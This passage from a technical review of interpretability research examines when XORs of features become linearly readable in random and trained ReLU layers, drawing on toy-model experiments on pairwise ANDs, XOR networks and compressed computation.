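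Two theoretical papers reach compatible conclusions for other input distributions, in the limit where the number of inputs, d, is large. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) covers inputs on a sphere. With well under d² random neurons, a trained readout can fit at most the linear part of a target, and with well under d³ it can fit at most the linear and quadratic parts. *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (2019) shows for Gaussian inputs that the error on a quadratic target stays above a fixed positive value even if the number of neurons per input grows without bound, unless the covariance of the random weights matches the target. Training could in principle create such a match by turning neurons towards the pairs that matter.

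### What copies change

In Roger's network, the skip connections keep the width equal to the input length d. If all d features are distinct, there are about d²/2 pairs but only d dimensions, most of which the individual features occupy. For d = 1,000, the mean R² over pairs is at most 0.002. It would be zero if every individual feature remained perfectly readable, because no dimensions would be left for the products of pairs.

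If the input contains r copies of each of k distinct features, then d = rk. Copying helps in two ways. A neuron's weights on the r copies of a feature add up to a typical size of √(r/d) = 1/√k, so the pair term is weaker than the single-feature term by a factor of about 1.25√k instead of 1.25√d. The number of pairs also falls from about d²/2 to about k²/2, while the width stays the same. The limit on the mean R² becomes 2r/(k − 1), which no longer constrains it once r reaches about k/2.

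| Distinct features | Copies of each | Pairs | Pair term relative to single-feature term | Highest possible mean R² at width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 499,500 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 200 | 5 | 19,900 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 4,950 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 100 | 45 | 0.25 | 1 (no limit) |

A limit of 1 removes the obstacle that explains Roger's negative result, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the XORs, because the random neurons still have to produce the products in enough different mixtures. In the last row, only 1,024 inputs exist, so 1,000 neurons come close to letting a probe read any function of the ten features, including three-way parities. A probe could also memorise the inputs, so a fair test would have to hold out whole combinations of features.

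### Sparse features escape the limit

The limit applies to R², which can be very different from a thresholded probe's accuracy, as the OR detector's 75% accuracy on balanced features shows.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* proves that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of 0/1 features from a single layer of random ReLU neurons if the features are sparse, meaning that no more than a fixed number are true at once. To keep the error below ε, the layer's width needs to grow only as 1/ε² times a power of the logarithm of the number of features. If a linear readout can also recover a and b themselves, it can recover their XOR, which equals a + b − 2(a AND b).

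For each pair, the readout in the proof adds the neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs. If only one of the two features is true, both groups have the same average activation, so they cancel. If both are true, the weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. With nothing else active, the two groups then average 0.80 and 0.33 in units of the typical weight, compared with 0.40 each when only one feature is true. The readout therefore responds only when both are true. Other active features add noise, which averages out as the layer gets wider. In a toy model trained to output ANDs, *Compressed Computation* found a similar pattern of readout weights when the first layer was frozen at random values.

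This doesn't contradict the count above. Suppose 100 features are each true 2% of the time. Two given features are both true on one input in 2,500, so the variance of their AND is about 0.0004. A readout with a typical error of 0.1 has a mean squared error of 0.01, which is 25 times that variance, so the readout explains none of the variance. But if the error never reaches 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 still classifies every input correctly. Roger's ±1 inputs are the opposite case, because every feature contributes to every neuron on every input.

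### What the controls leave open

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* suggests that its result on random layers could explain Marks's XOR probes. The shuffled LLaMA results are some evidence against this explanation, because the effect should appear in a network with random weights. They don't refute it, because the theorem assumes that the layer receives clean features and that few of them are active. In the shuffled network, the speaker's name and "not" reach the final token only through scrambled attention, mixed with everything else in the sentence.

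Shuffling destroys both any computation that the model learned to perform on a and b together and whatever training did to make a and b strong, clean and redundant. Roger's result shows that redundancy can be enough for an XOR probe to succeed even if all the nonlinear computation is random. So the XOR probe's failure in the shuffled model is not evidence that the trained model learned to compute XORs, or even that it learned to compute any useful function of a and b. Marks accepted that LLaMA might be more redundant than he had expected. Another respondent rejected the comparison with random weights, arguing that a random network would lack the general-purpose representations that training favours.

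A more informative control would randomise either the arrangement of the features or the computation applied to them, but not both. For example, a researcher could take a trained model's activations at a layer where the XOR is not yet readable, pass them through a randomly initialised layer and probe the output. If the XOR became readable, the trained arrangement of the features would be enough, without any learned computation on the pair.

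Trained and untrained networks are easier to compare when they are small, because the experimenter can probe the same network with the same inputs before training. If the features are balanced and each appears only once, an untrained layer much narrower than the number of pairs can explain little of the average XOR, so a clear improvement after training is informative. If the features are sparse, a wide enough untrained layer may already pass a thresholded XOR test, even on inputs where both features are true, so passing the same test after training does not show that the network learned anything about XOR.

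## Training one layer to compute every pairwise AND

Random ReLU layers can make the AND of sparse features readable without any training, so an experiment on trained layers has to show what training adds. *Compressed Computation* describes how Adam Newgas, an independent researcher, trained small networks in 2025 to output the AND of every pair of their inputs, then worked out how the hidden layer did it. He also calculated how a linear readout could obtain XOR from the circuit he had found, but he did not train the networks to output XOR or train a probe for it. The claims about XOR below are therefore inferred from the weights.

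### The task and the network

The task, Universal-AND, comes from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, by Kaarel Hänni, Jake Mendel, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lawrence Chan. The input is m Boolean features, at most s of which are true at once. A single ReLU layer has to produce activations from which a linear readout can recover the AND of any pair. The readout must be within a tolerance ε of the correct value on every permitted input, which is stricter than the standard for an ordinary probe, whose output only has to fall on the right side of a threshold.

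In most of his runs, Newgas used only 1,000 neurons, with m = 100 and s = 3. The task would be trivial with 4,950 neurons, one for each pair.

The hidden layer received each input separately, so the inputs were not in superposition and only the neurons were scarce. The readout had one output for every ordered pair, for a total of 10,000 outputs and 10 million weights, compared with 100,000 weights into the hidden layer. Newgas meant the readout to stand in for later layers that need many of the ANDs, or for probes a researcher might train.

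Every training example had exactly three true features, chosen at random. In each example, three of the 4,950 pairs have both features true, 291 have one and 4,656 have neither. A network that always outputs zero is therefore correct for 99.94% of the pairs. To keep the network from learning to do this, Newgas weighted the root-mean-square loss so that the three kinds of pair contributed equally. One pair with both features true counts as much as 97 pairs with one or 1,552 pairs with neither. He also used weight decay, which penalises large weights, and trained for 6,000 epochs.

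### A circuit with two weights

After training, the 100 input weights of a typical neuron clustered around two values, one positive and one negative. Newgas gives 0.1 and −0.25 as representative, with the positive weight on about three quarters of the inputs. Only the signs and the ratio of the two values matter, because the readout can compensate for their overall scale. He found no pattern in how the two weights were assigned to inputs. The average weight is close to zero, so the effects of active inputs roughly cancel over many neurons.

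The circuit is dense, meaning every neuron responds to every input and contributes to every output. For the case of three active inputs, Newgas charted the weights of layers with 20, 200, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 neurons. He reports the same design at almost every width, with more noise in narrower layers.

To see how it computes AND, take two inputs, v₁ and v₂. They divide the neurons into four classes:

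- class A has the positive weight on both, and makes up p² of the neurons, where p is the proportion of positive weights;
- class B1 has the positive weight on v₁ and the negative one on v₂, and makes up p(1 − p);
- class B2 has them the other way round, and also makes up p(1 − p);
- class C has the negative weight on both, and makes up (1 − p)².

The paper also gives p(1 − p) for class C, which must be a mistake, because the four proportions would then add up to 1.125 at p = 0.75. With the correct formula, (1 − p)², 1,000 neurons divide into about 562, 188, 188 and 62.

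Newgas sets the bias to 0.05 and ignores the other 98 inputs for the moment. The activations are then:

| v₁, v₂ | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any function of v₁ and v₂ is a weighted sum of these four columns, and we can solve for the weights one row at a time. For AND, only class A is active in the bottom row, so its weight must be 1/0.25 = 4. The output should be 0 in the two middle rows, so B1 and B2 each get a weight of −4. In the top row all four classes have the same activation, so the weights must add up to zero, and class C gets 4. Newgas found that these combinations closely matched the readout weights his networks had learned for AND.

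The same steps give the readouts for a single input and for XOR:

| Readout | A | B1 | B2 | C | Size of the weights, relative to v₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 4 | 8/3 | −4 | −8/3 | 1 |
| v₁ AND v₂ | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 1.3 |
| v₁ XOR v₂ | 0 | 20/3 | 20/3 | −40/3 | 3.5 |

The first row differs from the printed formula, which is 4A − 4B1 + (8/3)B2 − (8/3)C. That formula gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 when only v₁ is true and 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 when only v₂ is true, so it computes v₂. Swapping B1 and B2 corrects it. The XOR formula is correct as printed.

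### What reading the XOR costs

*Compressed Computation* does not give a single number for how much larger the XOR's readout weights are. The last column of the table does, assuming the readout spreads each class's total weight evenly over the neurons in that class. A total weight of c on a fraction f of d neurons then adds c²/(fd) to the sum of squared weights. At p = 0.75, the sum is 265/d for v₁, 455/d for AND and 3,319/d for XOR. The square root of the sum is 3.5 times as large for XOR as for v₁.

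Class C has the fewest neurons but the largest total weight, and it accounts for 86% of the XOR's squared weight. More than half of the layer does not help distinguish XOR from a sum. Class A contributes nothing because its activation rises by 0.1 for each true input, so it contains no product term.

If the probe can also add an unpenalised constant, both readouts need smaller weights, and the ratio falls to about 2.6. A penalty on absolute instead of squared weights (L1) also favours v₁ here, by a factor of two. Newgas notes that the preference can reverse under L1 for some values of p. His simplified table does not show how, because its class totals do not depend on p.

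Reading out the XOR takes large weights because its salience is low. Each neuron's activation splits into a constant, a part that follows v₁, a part that follows v₂ and a part that follows their XOR. In class B1, for example, the activation is 0.05 + 0.05v₁ − 0.1v₂ + 0.05(v₁ XOR v₂). The root mean square over all neurons is 0.031 for the XOR part and 0.089 for the v₁ part. The XOR's salience is thus about 35% of a basic feature's, even though the network was not designed to make it weak.

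The split also shows why an intervention on this network would be hard to interpret. Since XOR equals v₁ + v₂ − 2 AND, the AND moves the activations along the same line as the XOR, twice as far and in the opposite direction. A researcher who changed the XOR component would change the AND outputs, and might conclude that the network uses the XOR. But the XOR is incidental, because training produced a direction for the two features occurring together, and the outputs use that direction as an AND.

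### Adding the other inputs

The truth table omits the effect of the other active inputs, which disturb each neuron by about as much as the values in the table. With three of them active, their combined effect has a standard deviation of 0.26, while the largest entry in the table is 0.25. A single neuron is therefore too noisy to use alone, and the circuit depends on averaging across neurons within each class.

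When exactly three inputs are active, the averages can be calculated exactly from Newgas's representative values. If j of these inputs have the negative weight on a given neuron, its total input is 0.3 − 0.35j + 0.05, or 0.35 − 0.35j. The neuron therefore outputs 0.35 if j is 0, and 0 otherwise. About 42% of the neurons are on for any given input.

Neurons in class B1 can be on only when v₂ is false, those in B2 only when v₁ is false, and those in C only when both are false. The XOR formula adds B1 and B2 and subtracts C twice, which leaves the cases where exactly one of v₁ and v₂ is false.

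The four classes remain distinguishable in these averages, so all three readouts still work, with somewhat different weights. XOR now needs 3.7 times the weight of v₁, with or without a free constant, and its salience is about 28% of a basic feature's. The typical errors with 1,000 neurons, again calculated from the representative values and not measured on a trained network, are:

| True features in the pair | Error reading v₁ | Error reading AND | Error reading XOR |
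|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| only v₁ | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| both | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

The XOR readout is exact when both features are true, which is where an OR detector fails. Its errors fall mainly on inputs where neither feature is true, because the large weight on class C amplifies the noise there. With a threshold of 0.5, about 2% of those inputs would be misclassified as true. Reducing XOR's worst error to the level of AND's would take nearly five times as many neurons.

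Newgas mentions that the circuit extends to three inputs, with eight classes instead of four, but that the error grows quickly. In the idealised circuit, reading the parity of three features takes about 13.5 times the weight of reading one feature, compared with 3.7 times for two. With 1,000 neurons, the typical error when none of the three is true would be 0.87, too large for the parity to be readable in practice. Matching the error of the pairwise XOR would take 13 times as many neurons. This fits Shah's proposal that incidental XORs become fainter the more features they combine.

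The calculation also suggests why three quarters of the weights are positive, which Newgas could not explain. In the discussion under his earlier forum post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, he guessed that the imbalance might improve AND but worsen other truth tables. Compared with an even split, a proportion of 0.75 lowers the mean squared error of AND by about 6% and raises that of XOR by about 14%, if the three kinds of pair count equally. So the guess looks right for neurons of this kind, although a proportion of 0.64 would lower the AND error further.

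### A probe that has never seen v₂

Marks argued in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* that readable XORs should stop probes from generalising. Newgas offered his weights as a response. He predicted that a regularised probe trained with v₂ always false would favour v₁, because of its smaller weights, and would still work when v₂ is true.

In the idealised circuit this holds exactly, though for a slightly different reason from the one he gives. The v₁ readout is the average activation of the neurons with a positive weight on v₁ minus the average of those with a negative one. That difference is 0 when v₁ is false and 0.197 when it is true, regardless of v₂. Of all the readouts that fit the data without v₂, this one has the smallest squared weights, so a lightly regularised probe should find it, with no XOR component. The probe still works when v₂ varies because v₂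 affects the neurons in the same way as the other 98 inputs, which did vary in training.

Marks's short, uniform texts gave his probes far less variation to learn from. The calculation therefore applies less to language models than to a layer in which all the features are interchangeable. Newgas didn't train such a probe on his networks either, though doing so would take little compute.

### Why not the sparse construction?

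Before anyone had looked closely at trained solutions, Hänni and co-authors had proved that a layer can compute every pairwise AND with far fewer neurons than pairs. Their main construction also uses two weight values, but they are 1 and 0, with a bias of −1. Each input has a weight of 1 on a given neuron with probability log²m/√d, which shrinks as the layer widens. Each neuron is therefore connected to a small random set of inputs, and its output is the number of active inputs in that set minus one, or zero if none is active.

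To compute v₁ AND v₂, the readout averages the neurons connected to both inputs. If both are true, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only v₁ is true, each outputs 0 unless another of its inputs is active. This is rare when each neuron connects to a small fraction of the inputs and few inputs are active, and the proof bounds the resulting error at the order of s²·log²m/√d. If neither is true, a neuron outputs a nonzero value only if at least two of its other inputs are active, and the bound shrinks to the order of s³·log⁴m/d.

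This construction would be worse than the learned circuit for reading XOR. With a bias of −1, every neuron outputs zero when only one input is active, just as it does when none are. The XOR of v₁ and v₂ is true when only v₁ is active and false when no input is, but no readout can tell these two cases apart. XOR requires the individual features as well as the ANDs, so a guarantee that every AND is readable doesn't extend to XOR. (When exactly three inputs are active, as in Newgas's data, a readout could recover v₁ indirectly by adding up its ANDs with the other 99 inputs, but their errors would add up too.) *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* extends the construction to ANDs of n features by changing the bias to 1 − n. Including some neurons for n = 1, with a bias of 0, would supply the missing individual features.

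The same paper's random layer, which has Gaussian weights and no bias, is closer to what Newgas's networks learned because it is dense and half its weights are negative. Newgas suggests that his two-valued weights may be a little more efficient, since Gaussian weights are often near zero and contribute little.

Newgas explains the preference for a dense circuit by comparing noise. In the sparse construction, the readout averages over only the neurons connected to both members of a pair. There are about dp² of these, where p is small, and the variance of the readout is of order s/(√d·log²m). In the dense circuit, each neuron is noisier and the readout weights have to grow in proportion to √s, but the readout uses all d neurons, and its variance is of order s²/d. By this estimate, the dense circuit has lower variance as long as s grows more slowly than √d/log²m.

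This comparison doesn't explain much at the size of the experiment. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, √d/log²m is about 1.5 (using natural logarithms), and s was 3, so the formula would favour the sparse construction if constant factors didn't matter. But they clearly do, because the construction's formula gives a connection probability of 0.67 at this size, and a neuron connected to two thirds of the inputs is not usefully sparse. Newgas presents the argument as approximate and says its steps still need proof.

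The theorem is just as far from describing toy networks. It requires a width of the order of log⁸m/ε². For 100 inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 20 million neurons before constant factors, compared with 4,950 for one neuron per pair. Shi and colleagues point out that the logarithmic factor alone is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs. They add that there is no guarantee that training would produce the construction, or that a probe fitted to a finite sample would recover the readout.

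His other explanation, weight decay, is more plausible. Newgas found no sign of the one-neuron-per-pair solution, even with 4,950 neurons, enough for every pair to have its own. That solution makes no errors, but its total squared weight is about 19,800 if each AND has two input weights and two readout weights of 1 (two because the outputs list each pair twice). The idealised dense circuit of the same width has a total of about 6,100 once the two layers are scaled to contribute equally, assuming that both decay at the same rate. Its typical errors are about 0.05 on pairs with neither feature true, small enough that a modest penalty on weights could easily favour the dense circuit.

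The loss function matters too. *Compressed Computation* used a root-mean-square loss, which squares the errors. On a related task with continuous values, *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) obtained a sparse code by training with higher powers of the error, though it calls the resemblance to Hänni's construction suggestive rather than exact.

### More active inputs, fewer neurons

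The two-valued circuit appears only when few inputs are active. With 100 inputs, other solutions began to appear when about ten were active (s = 10), particularly in layers with no more neurons than inputs. The estimated variance grows with s²/d, where d is the number of neurons, so going from three active inputs to ten requires about 11 times as many neurons for the same accuracy.

Some of these networks output roughly 0.4(v₁ + v₂) instead of AND. Least squares gives the factor 0.4 for a multiple of the sum when pairs with zero, one and two active features count equally. The outputs for those pairs are then 0, 0.4 and 0.8, where the targets are 0, 0 and 1. This additive solution has no product of v₁ and v₂ in its outputs, so the output weights give no evidence of an XOR. It is unknown whether the hidden layer still holds a faint one, because Newgas didn't probe for it.

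In other runs the first layer barely changed from its random starting values, and the learning happened in the readout. These networks failed in a different way, which could matter for XOR because one would expect incidental XORs in a random layer. At s = 50 with only 100 neurons, Newgas describes another arrangement, with a more even spread of weights and no neurons of class C. The XOR readout above puts its largest weight on that class, so it would have to change.

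The published results don't show where one kind of solution replaces another. Newgas measured how closely the weights matched two values for various combinations of d and s, but he did not do a full sweep. In the forum post, he asks for one to check whether the loss follows his variance formula. He also describes a variant there in which the number of active inputs varied between examples. As he expected, the weights clustered less tightly around two values, because different levels of activity favour different weights. He saw no surprising changes.

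### Freezing the first layer

For XOR, Newgas's most informative variant froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. The readout weights, which he charted for 10,000 neurons, showed a similar pattern, and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. In a smaller test with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, Hänni's team had found that freshly randomised, frozen weights gave errors comparable to those of trained weights. They considered the evidence weak because they did not yet know how small an error should count as success.

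Training improved the accuracy of AND, but it did not create the mixture of neurons that makes AND readable. The same must be true of XOR, because its readout uses the same four classes. *Compressed Computation* offers an alternative reading of the whole experiment, in which a linear readout can recover any Boolean function of sparse Boolean features, with some error, if the layer holds those features along sufficiently random directions. Roger's untrained networks with redundant inputs suggest the same for features that are not sparse.

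Forcing the network's weights into the two-valued pattern brought no benefit. Newgas expected the constrained network to learn easily because it has so few free parameters, but it converged more slowly than one that could adjust every weight. He also doesn't expect such clean weights outside toy models.

### From trained pairs to arbitrary pairs

In the forum post, Newgas uses the circuit to explain in two steps why XORs are readable in language models. The first step is that a circuit for one Boolean function of two features also makes their XOR readable. This follows directly from the four classes if the noise is low enough.

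The second step concerns XORs of unrelated features, which puzzled Marks. If a layer has to compute ANDs within each of two separate groups of features, using every neuron for each group reduces the error, because errors average out over more neurons. Both groups would then be spread over the whole layer, and a probe could read the XOR of a feature from one group and a feature from the other, even though no output ever combined them.

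*Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* does not test this. Its loss included the AND of every pair, so the trained networks contained no unrelated features, and Newgas lists training on a subset of pairs as future work. The frozen layer offers some support, because random weights mix all pairs regardless of which outputs are required. But a trained layer could also use separate neurons for the two groups if interference between them added more error than the extra averaging removed.

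Newgas didn't vary the correlation between features, which could change the result in either direction. In his data, v₁ is true 3% of the time overall and 2% of the time when v₂ is true, so the features are nearly independent. If two features often occurred together, their AND would affect an unweighted loss more, and the network might learn to compute it more accurately than the others, while a network could ignore the AND of two features that never occurred together.

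## Training XOR outputs through a narrow hidden layer

Newgas trained his networks to output ANDs, and XOR was readable only as a by-product. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to output XOR itself. They were studying inhibition in vision models, in which negative weights stop a feature from responding to the wrong images, and no network can compute XOR without negative weights. Because the networks were trained to output the XORs, the hidden layer must contain a direction for every XOR that the network gets right. The experiment can show how a layer produces those directions when it has too few neurons to compute each XOR separately.

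### Six XORs from twelve inputs

The 12 binary inputs form six pairs, and each of the six outputs should equal the XOR of one pair. The network has one hidden layer of 12, 10, 8 or 6 ReLU neurons. The outputs also pass through a ReLU, and both layers have biases.

In training, each pair is off with probability 0.95. Otherwise, a fair coin sets each of its two inputs to 0 or 1. Exactly one input of a pair is true in 2.5% of examples, and both are true in 1.25%. The two inputs are strongly correlated: if they were independent and equally rare, both would be true in only 0.06% of examples, a twentieth as often. This correlation keeps OR from being a close approximation of XOR. A network that outputs OR is wrong half as often as one that always outputs zero, whereas with independent inputs it would be wrong about one seventy-eighth as often.

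The loss weights each output's squared error by 0.9^i, where i is the number of the pair, so the sixth output counts 59% as much as the first. Hamblin and colleagues trained on 20,000 batches of 600 examples. They found it hard to train on such sparse inputs, so they started from 1,000 random seeds at each width and kept the best network. The results describe the best solutions found, which may differ from typical ones.

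### Why twelve neurons, and why inhibition

XOR takes two ReLU neurons per pair if the inputs cannot bypass the hidden layer, so separate circuits for six pairs take 12. The ReLU on the output doesn't reduce the number for a single pair, because an output that depends on one neuron can only rise or only fall with that neuron's weighted sum. It therefore can't separate the inputs where XOR is true from those where it is false.

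Some weights must be negative because, when a is already true, turning on b must lower their XOR from 1 to 0. If every weight were positive or zero, turning on an input could never lower an output.

The negative weights can be in either layer. In the circuit ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), they are in the first layer, and both neurons are silent when both inputs are true. The alternative is

XOR = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1),

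where the first neuron responds to either input, the second responds only to both, and the negative weight is in the second layer. When both inputs are true, the first neuron contributes +2 to the output and the second contributes −2.

Hamblin and colleagues measured such contributions, which they call attributions. They multiplied each hidden neuron's activation by the effect of a small change in that neuron on the output, then summed the positive and negative results separately. In the 12-neuron network, when both members of a pair were true, that pair's output received both excitation and inhibition, as expected if the network computes XOR as OR minus AND. The network had therefore not learned the difference circuit, in which the output would have no excitation and inhibition to cancel.

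If a pair's neurons depend only on a + b, swapping the basic features a and b leaves the activations unchanged, so when only one of them is true, no probe can recover which. In the difference circuit, the neurons are inactive for both (0,0) and (1,1), so a probe can't distinguish those two inputs. A network trained only on XOR can thus have an XOR direction without separate directions for a and b, the reverse of what Marks saw in LLaMA. Hamblin and colleagues didn't run probes, so it is unknown how much information about a and b their trained networks lost.

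### Two active pairs

Every network was tested on all 4,096 possible inputs. The 12-neuron network made no errors, but the narrower networks did, and their loss rose steadily with the number of outputs that should have been 1.

The test inputs are much harder than the training data. About 98% of training examples have at most one pair with anything true, but only 19 of the 4,096 test inputs do. The number of true XORs is also an imperfect measure of how many pairs have anything true. Of the 384 inputs with exactly one true XOR, 372 have at least one other pair with both members true.

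A small hand-made circuit shows how sharing neurons produces errors of this kind. Take two pairs with sums s₁ = a₁ + b₁ and s₂ = a₂ + b₂. Give each pair its own neuron, ReLU(s₁) or ReLU(s₂), but let them share the inhibitory neuron q = ReLU(s₁ + s₂ − 1). The outputs are

ReLU(s₁ − 2q) and ReLU(s₂ − 2q).

If only the first pair is active, q works as its AND neuron and the first output is correct. q also inhibits the second output, but the ReLU there turns the negative value into zero. If one member of each pair is true, both outputs should be 1, but q is 1 even though neither pair has both members true, so both outputs are 0. The circuit uses three neurons instead of four, but when both pairs are active, each one suppresses the other's output.

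The same construction handles all six pairs with seven neurons and is exact on every input with at most one active pair. Wider layers can include several inhibitory neurons, each shared by fewer pairs. The following table compares this shared design with two designs in which pairs share no neurons. It lists expected training losses for hand-built networks, calculated here from the training distribution, and includes no measurements of the trained networks.

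| Hidden neurons | Least important pairs dropped | Least important pairs get one neuron each | Inhibitory neurons shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.026 |

A pair with one neuron outputs 2/3 whenever at least one input is true, which is the best compromise between the targets of 1 for one true input and 0 for two. Even with six neurons, the sharing design has to drop the sixth pair.

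Sharing therefore reduces squared error on this task, and the trained networks seem to have done it. In the narrow networks, activity in one pair produced large attributions to the outputs of other pairs. Hamblin and colleagues report that performance was still good on the inputs they used to measure attributions, where at most one XOR is true. But the attributions between pairs appear to include both excitation and inhibition, while the hand-made circuit has only inhibition, so the trained networks probably mixed the pairs more thoroughly than that circuit does.

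It is harder to rule out that a narrow network also failed to learn one output, because the losses are grouped by how many XORs are true, not by which ones. An unlearned sixth output would only add to the spread within each group.

### The absolute-value model

For 0/1 values, a XOR b equals |a − b|, so the most similar task is computing absolute values. Hamblin and colleagues also trained networks of the same four widths on this task, with six inputs that were zero 99% of the time. (The paper gives the range of the nonzero values as 0 to 1, but it must be −1 to 1, since otherwise the output would equal the input.) As with XOR, 12 neurons were enough for a perfect score, and the loss of narrower networks rose with the number of active features. But in the 12-neuron network, unlike its XOR counterpart, each input only excited its own output. Absolute value needs no inhibition in the second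 layer, because ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are never active together.

The experiment follows an earlier one in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network in that experiment had 100 inputs and 40 neurons, a fifth of the number needed to give each input its own circuit. When inputs were nonzero at least 30% of the time, each neuron was used for a single feature. As inputs became sparser, heavily shared neurons appeared at 3%, at first only for features of low importance, and at 0.1% every neuron was heavily shared.

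One of the smaller networks illustrates how features shared neurons. A neuron might read one feature with a weight of 2 and another with −1/2, and write to their outputs with weights of 1/2 and 2. Each feature then reaches its own output at the right strength. The second feature changes the first output by only a quarter of its value, but the first changes the second output by four times its value. Another neuron inhibits the second output whenever this larger interference would occur. The inhibition is stronger than needed, so the output's ReLU sets the negative result to zero. As in the hand-made XOR circuit, the network avoids a false positive but risks missing a feature when both are active.

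### Do narrow networks share neurons or drop targets?

Work on a task with a simpler function gave less favourable results. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the task in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) to test a method of splitting a network's weights into parts. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons has to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. Unlike an XOR, each output depends on a single input, so the task never requires a product of two features.

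The network had a skip connection around the hidden layer, and a fixed random embedding mapped the inputs into a 1,000-dimensional space. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and none of the rest. The 50 neurons therefore seemed to be computing 100 ReLUs, but Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" because they weren't sure that it was computation in superposition.

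Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the embedding. The 100 random directions are not exactly perpendicular, so the skip connection returns each input with small amounts of the others mixed in. The hidden layer has to correct this, and its real target is

ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the overlaps between the embedding directions. With M set to zero, a network trained on sparse inputs no longer beat the baseline of 0.083 per feature. A random M restored the advantage, which grew with the size of its entries up to about 0.03. That is close to the typical overlap of random directions in 1,000 dimensions, 1/√1000 ≈ 0.032. When Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with M and continued its training without M, the loss went straight back to the baseline, so the mixing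 had not merely helped training find a good solution.

They only partly explain how the network uses M. The neurons mostly read from and write to the 50 directions in which M is strongest. Weights built from M alone also beat the baseline, but by less than the trained network does.

### What the loss exponent changes

In July 2026, Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim, who had also worked on the two earlier papers, removed the skip connection and varied the loss. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* reports that under squared error, the 50 neurons learned half of the features and ignored the rest. The coefficient of variation of the error across features (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.999. It would be 1 if exactly half the features had no error and the rest had equal errors.

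With loss exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, the network learned all 100 features about equally well, and the coefficient of variation fell to between 0.028 and 0.046. Results varied little across ten random seeds. In the fourth-power network, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Swapping activations between features gave good evidence for this code. When one feature's activation values were placed on the neurons of another feature that used the same number of neurons, the second feature's output was always the strongest. The baseline that ignores half of the features had 28 times the trained network's fourth-power loss.

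A short calculation explains why the exponent matters so much. Suppose a single feature is active with value 1, its own output responds with strength g, and the rest of the response leaks into the other 99 outputs. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower limit for such leakage. With F features and d neurons, its average square is at least (F − d)/(d(F − 1)) times g², which is g²/99 here. The squared errors of all 100 outputs then add up to at least

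(1 − g)² + g²,

which is smallest at g = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. Ignoring half of the features gives an error of 1 for one half and 0 for the other, which also averages 1/2. Squared error thus gains nothing from sharing when one feature is active at a time.

For fourth powers, the smallest possible sum is

(1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99.

Its minimum is about 0.006, at g = 0.82, while ignoring half of the features still gives a loss of 1/2. The trained network's outputs had an average strength of 0.81, very close to the optimal 0.82. The network's actual advantage was smaller than expected from the calculation, presumably because it also had to handle several active features at once and output zero for negative inputs.

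By the same reasoning, M could help because it makes some directions in the output space matter more than others. A layer that covers the 50 strongest directions then misses less than half of the target, whereas without M all directions matter equally and 50 neurons can cover only half of them.

Borobia and colleagues compared the two losses in 400 small networks that varied in width, number of features and sparsity. Under squared error, the average squared leakage was 19 to 32 times the lower limit, even with the best linear readout. Under fourth-power loss, it was within 0.02% of the limit. They also calculated how many features can be active before, in the worst case, some feature becomes impossible to recover with any linear rule. That number was 1 under squared error, while under fourth-power loss it rose from about 4.5 in the narrowest networks to 10.5 in the widest. This matters for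 XOR probes because a XOR b can't be computed from a layer that has dropped feature a.

### Reading the XOR networks in this light

Hamblin's networks used squared error, but for two reasons the calculation above doesn't support the expectation that the narrow ones dropped some of their XORs.

Output directions are forced to overlap only when there are more outputs than neurons. The XOR networks had six outputs and at least six neurons, so there was always room for six perpendicular XOR directions. They did, however, have too few separate nonlinear functions to compute the XORs exactly.

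The calculation also counts positive and negative leakage as equally harmful, because the compressed-computation network had no ReLU on its outputs. In the XOR and absolute-value networks, an output ReLU removes negative leakage. The absolute-value network with 100 features and 40 neurons had more outputs than neurons and was trained on squared error, yet it shared neurons once the inputs were sparse enough. So squared error alone doesn't make a network drop targets. Adding only an output ReLU to the compressed-computation network would show how much of the difference between the networks the ReLU explains.

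The dispute is still a reason for caution about the kind of evidence the XOR experiment offers. A loss below that of a network without sharing is easy to mistake for computation in superposition, as happened with M, and an average over outputs can hide the failure of some of them. The importance weights make a hidden failure more likely in the XOR networks, because neglecting the sixth output raises the loss least.

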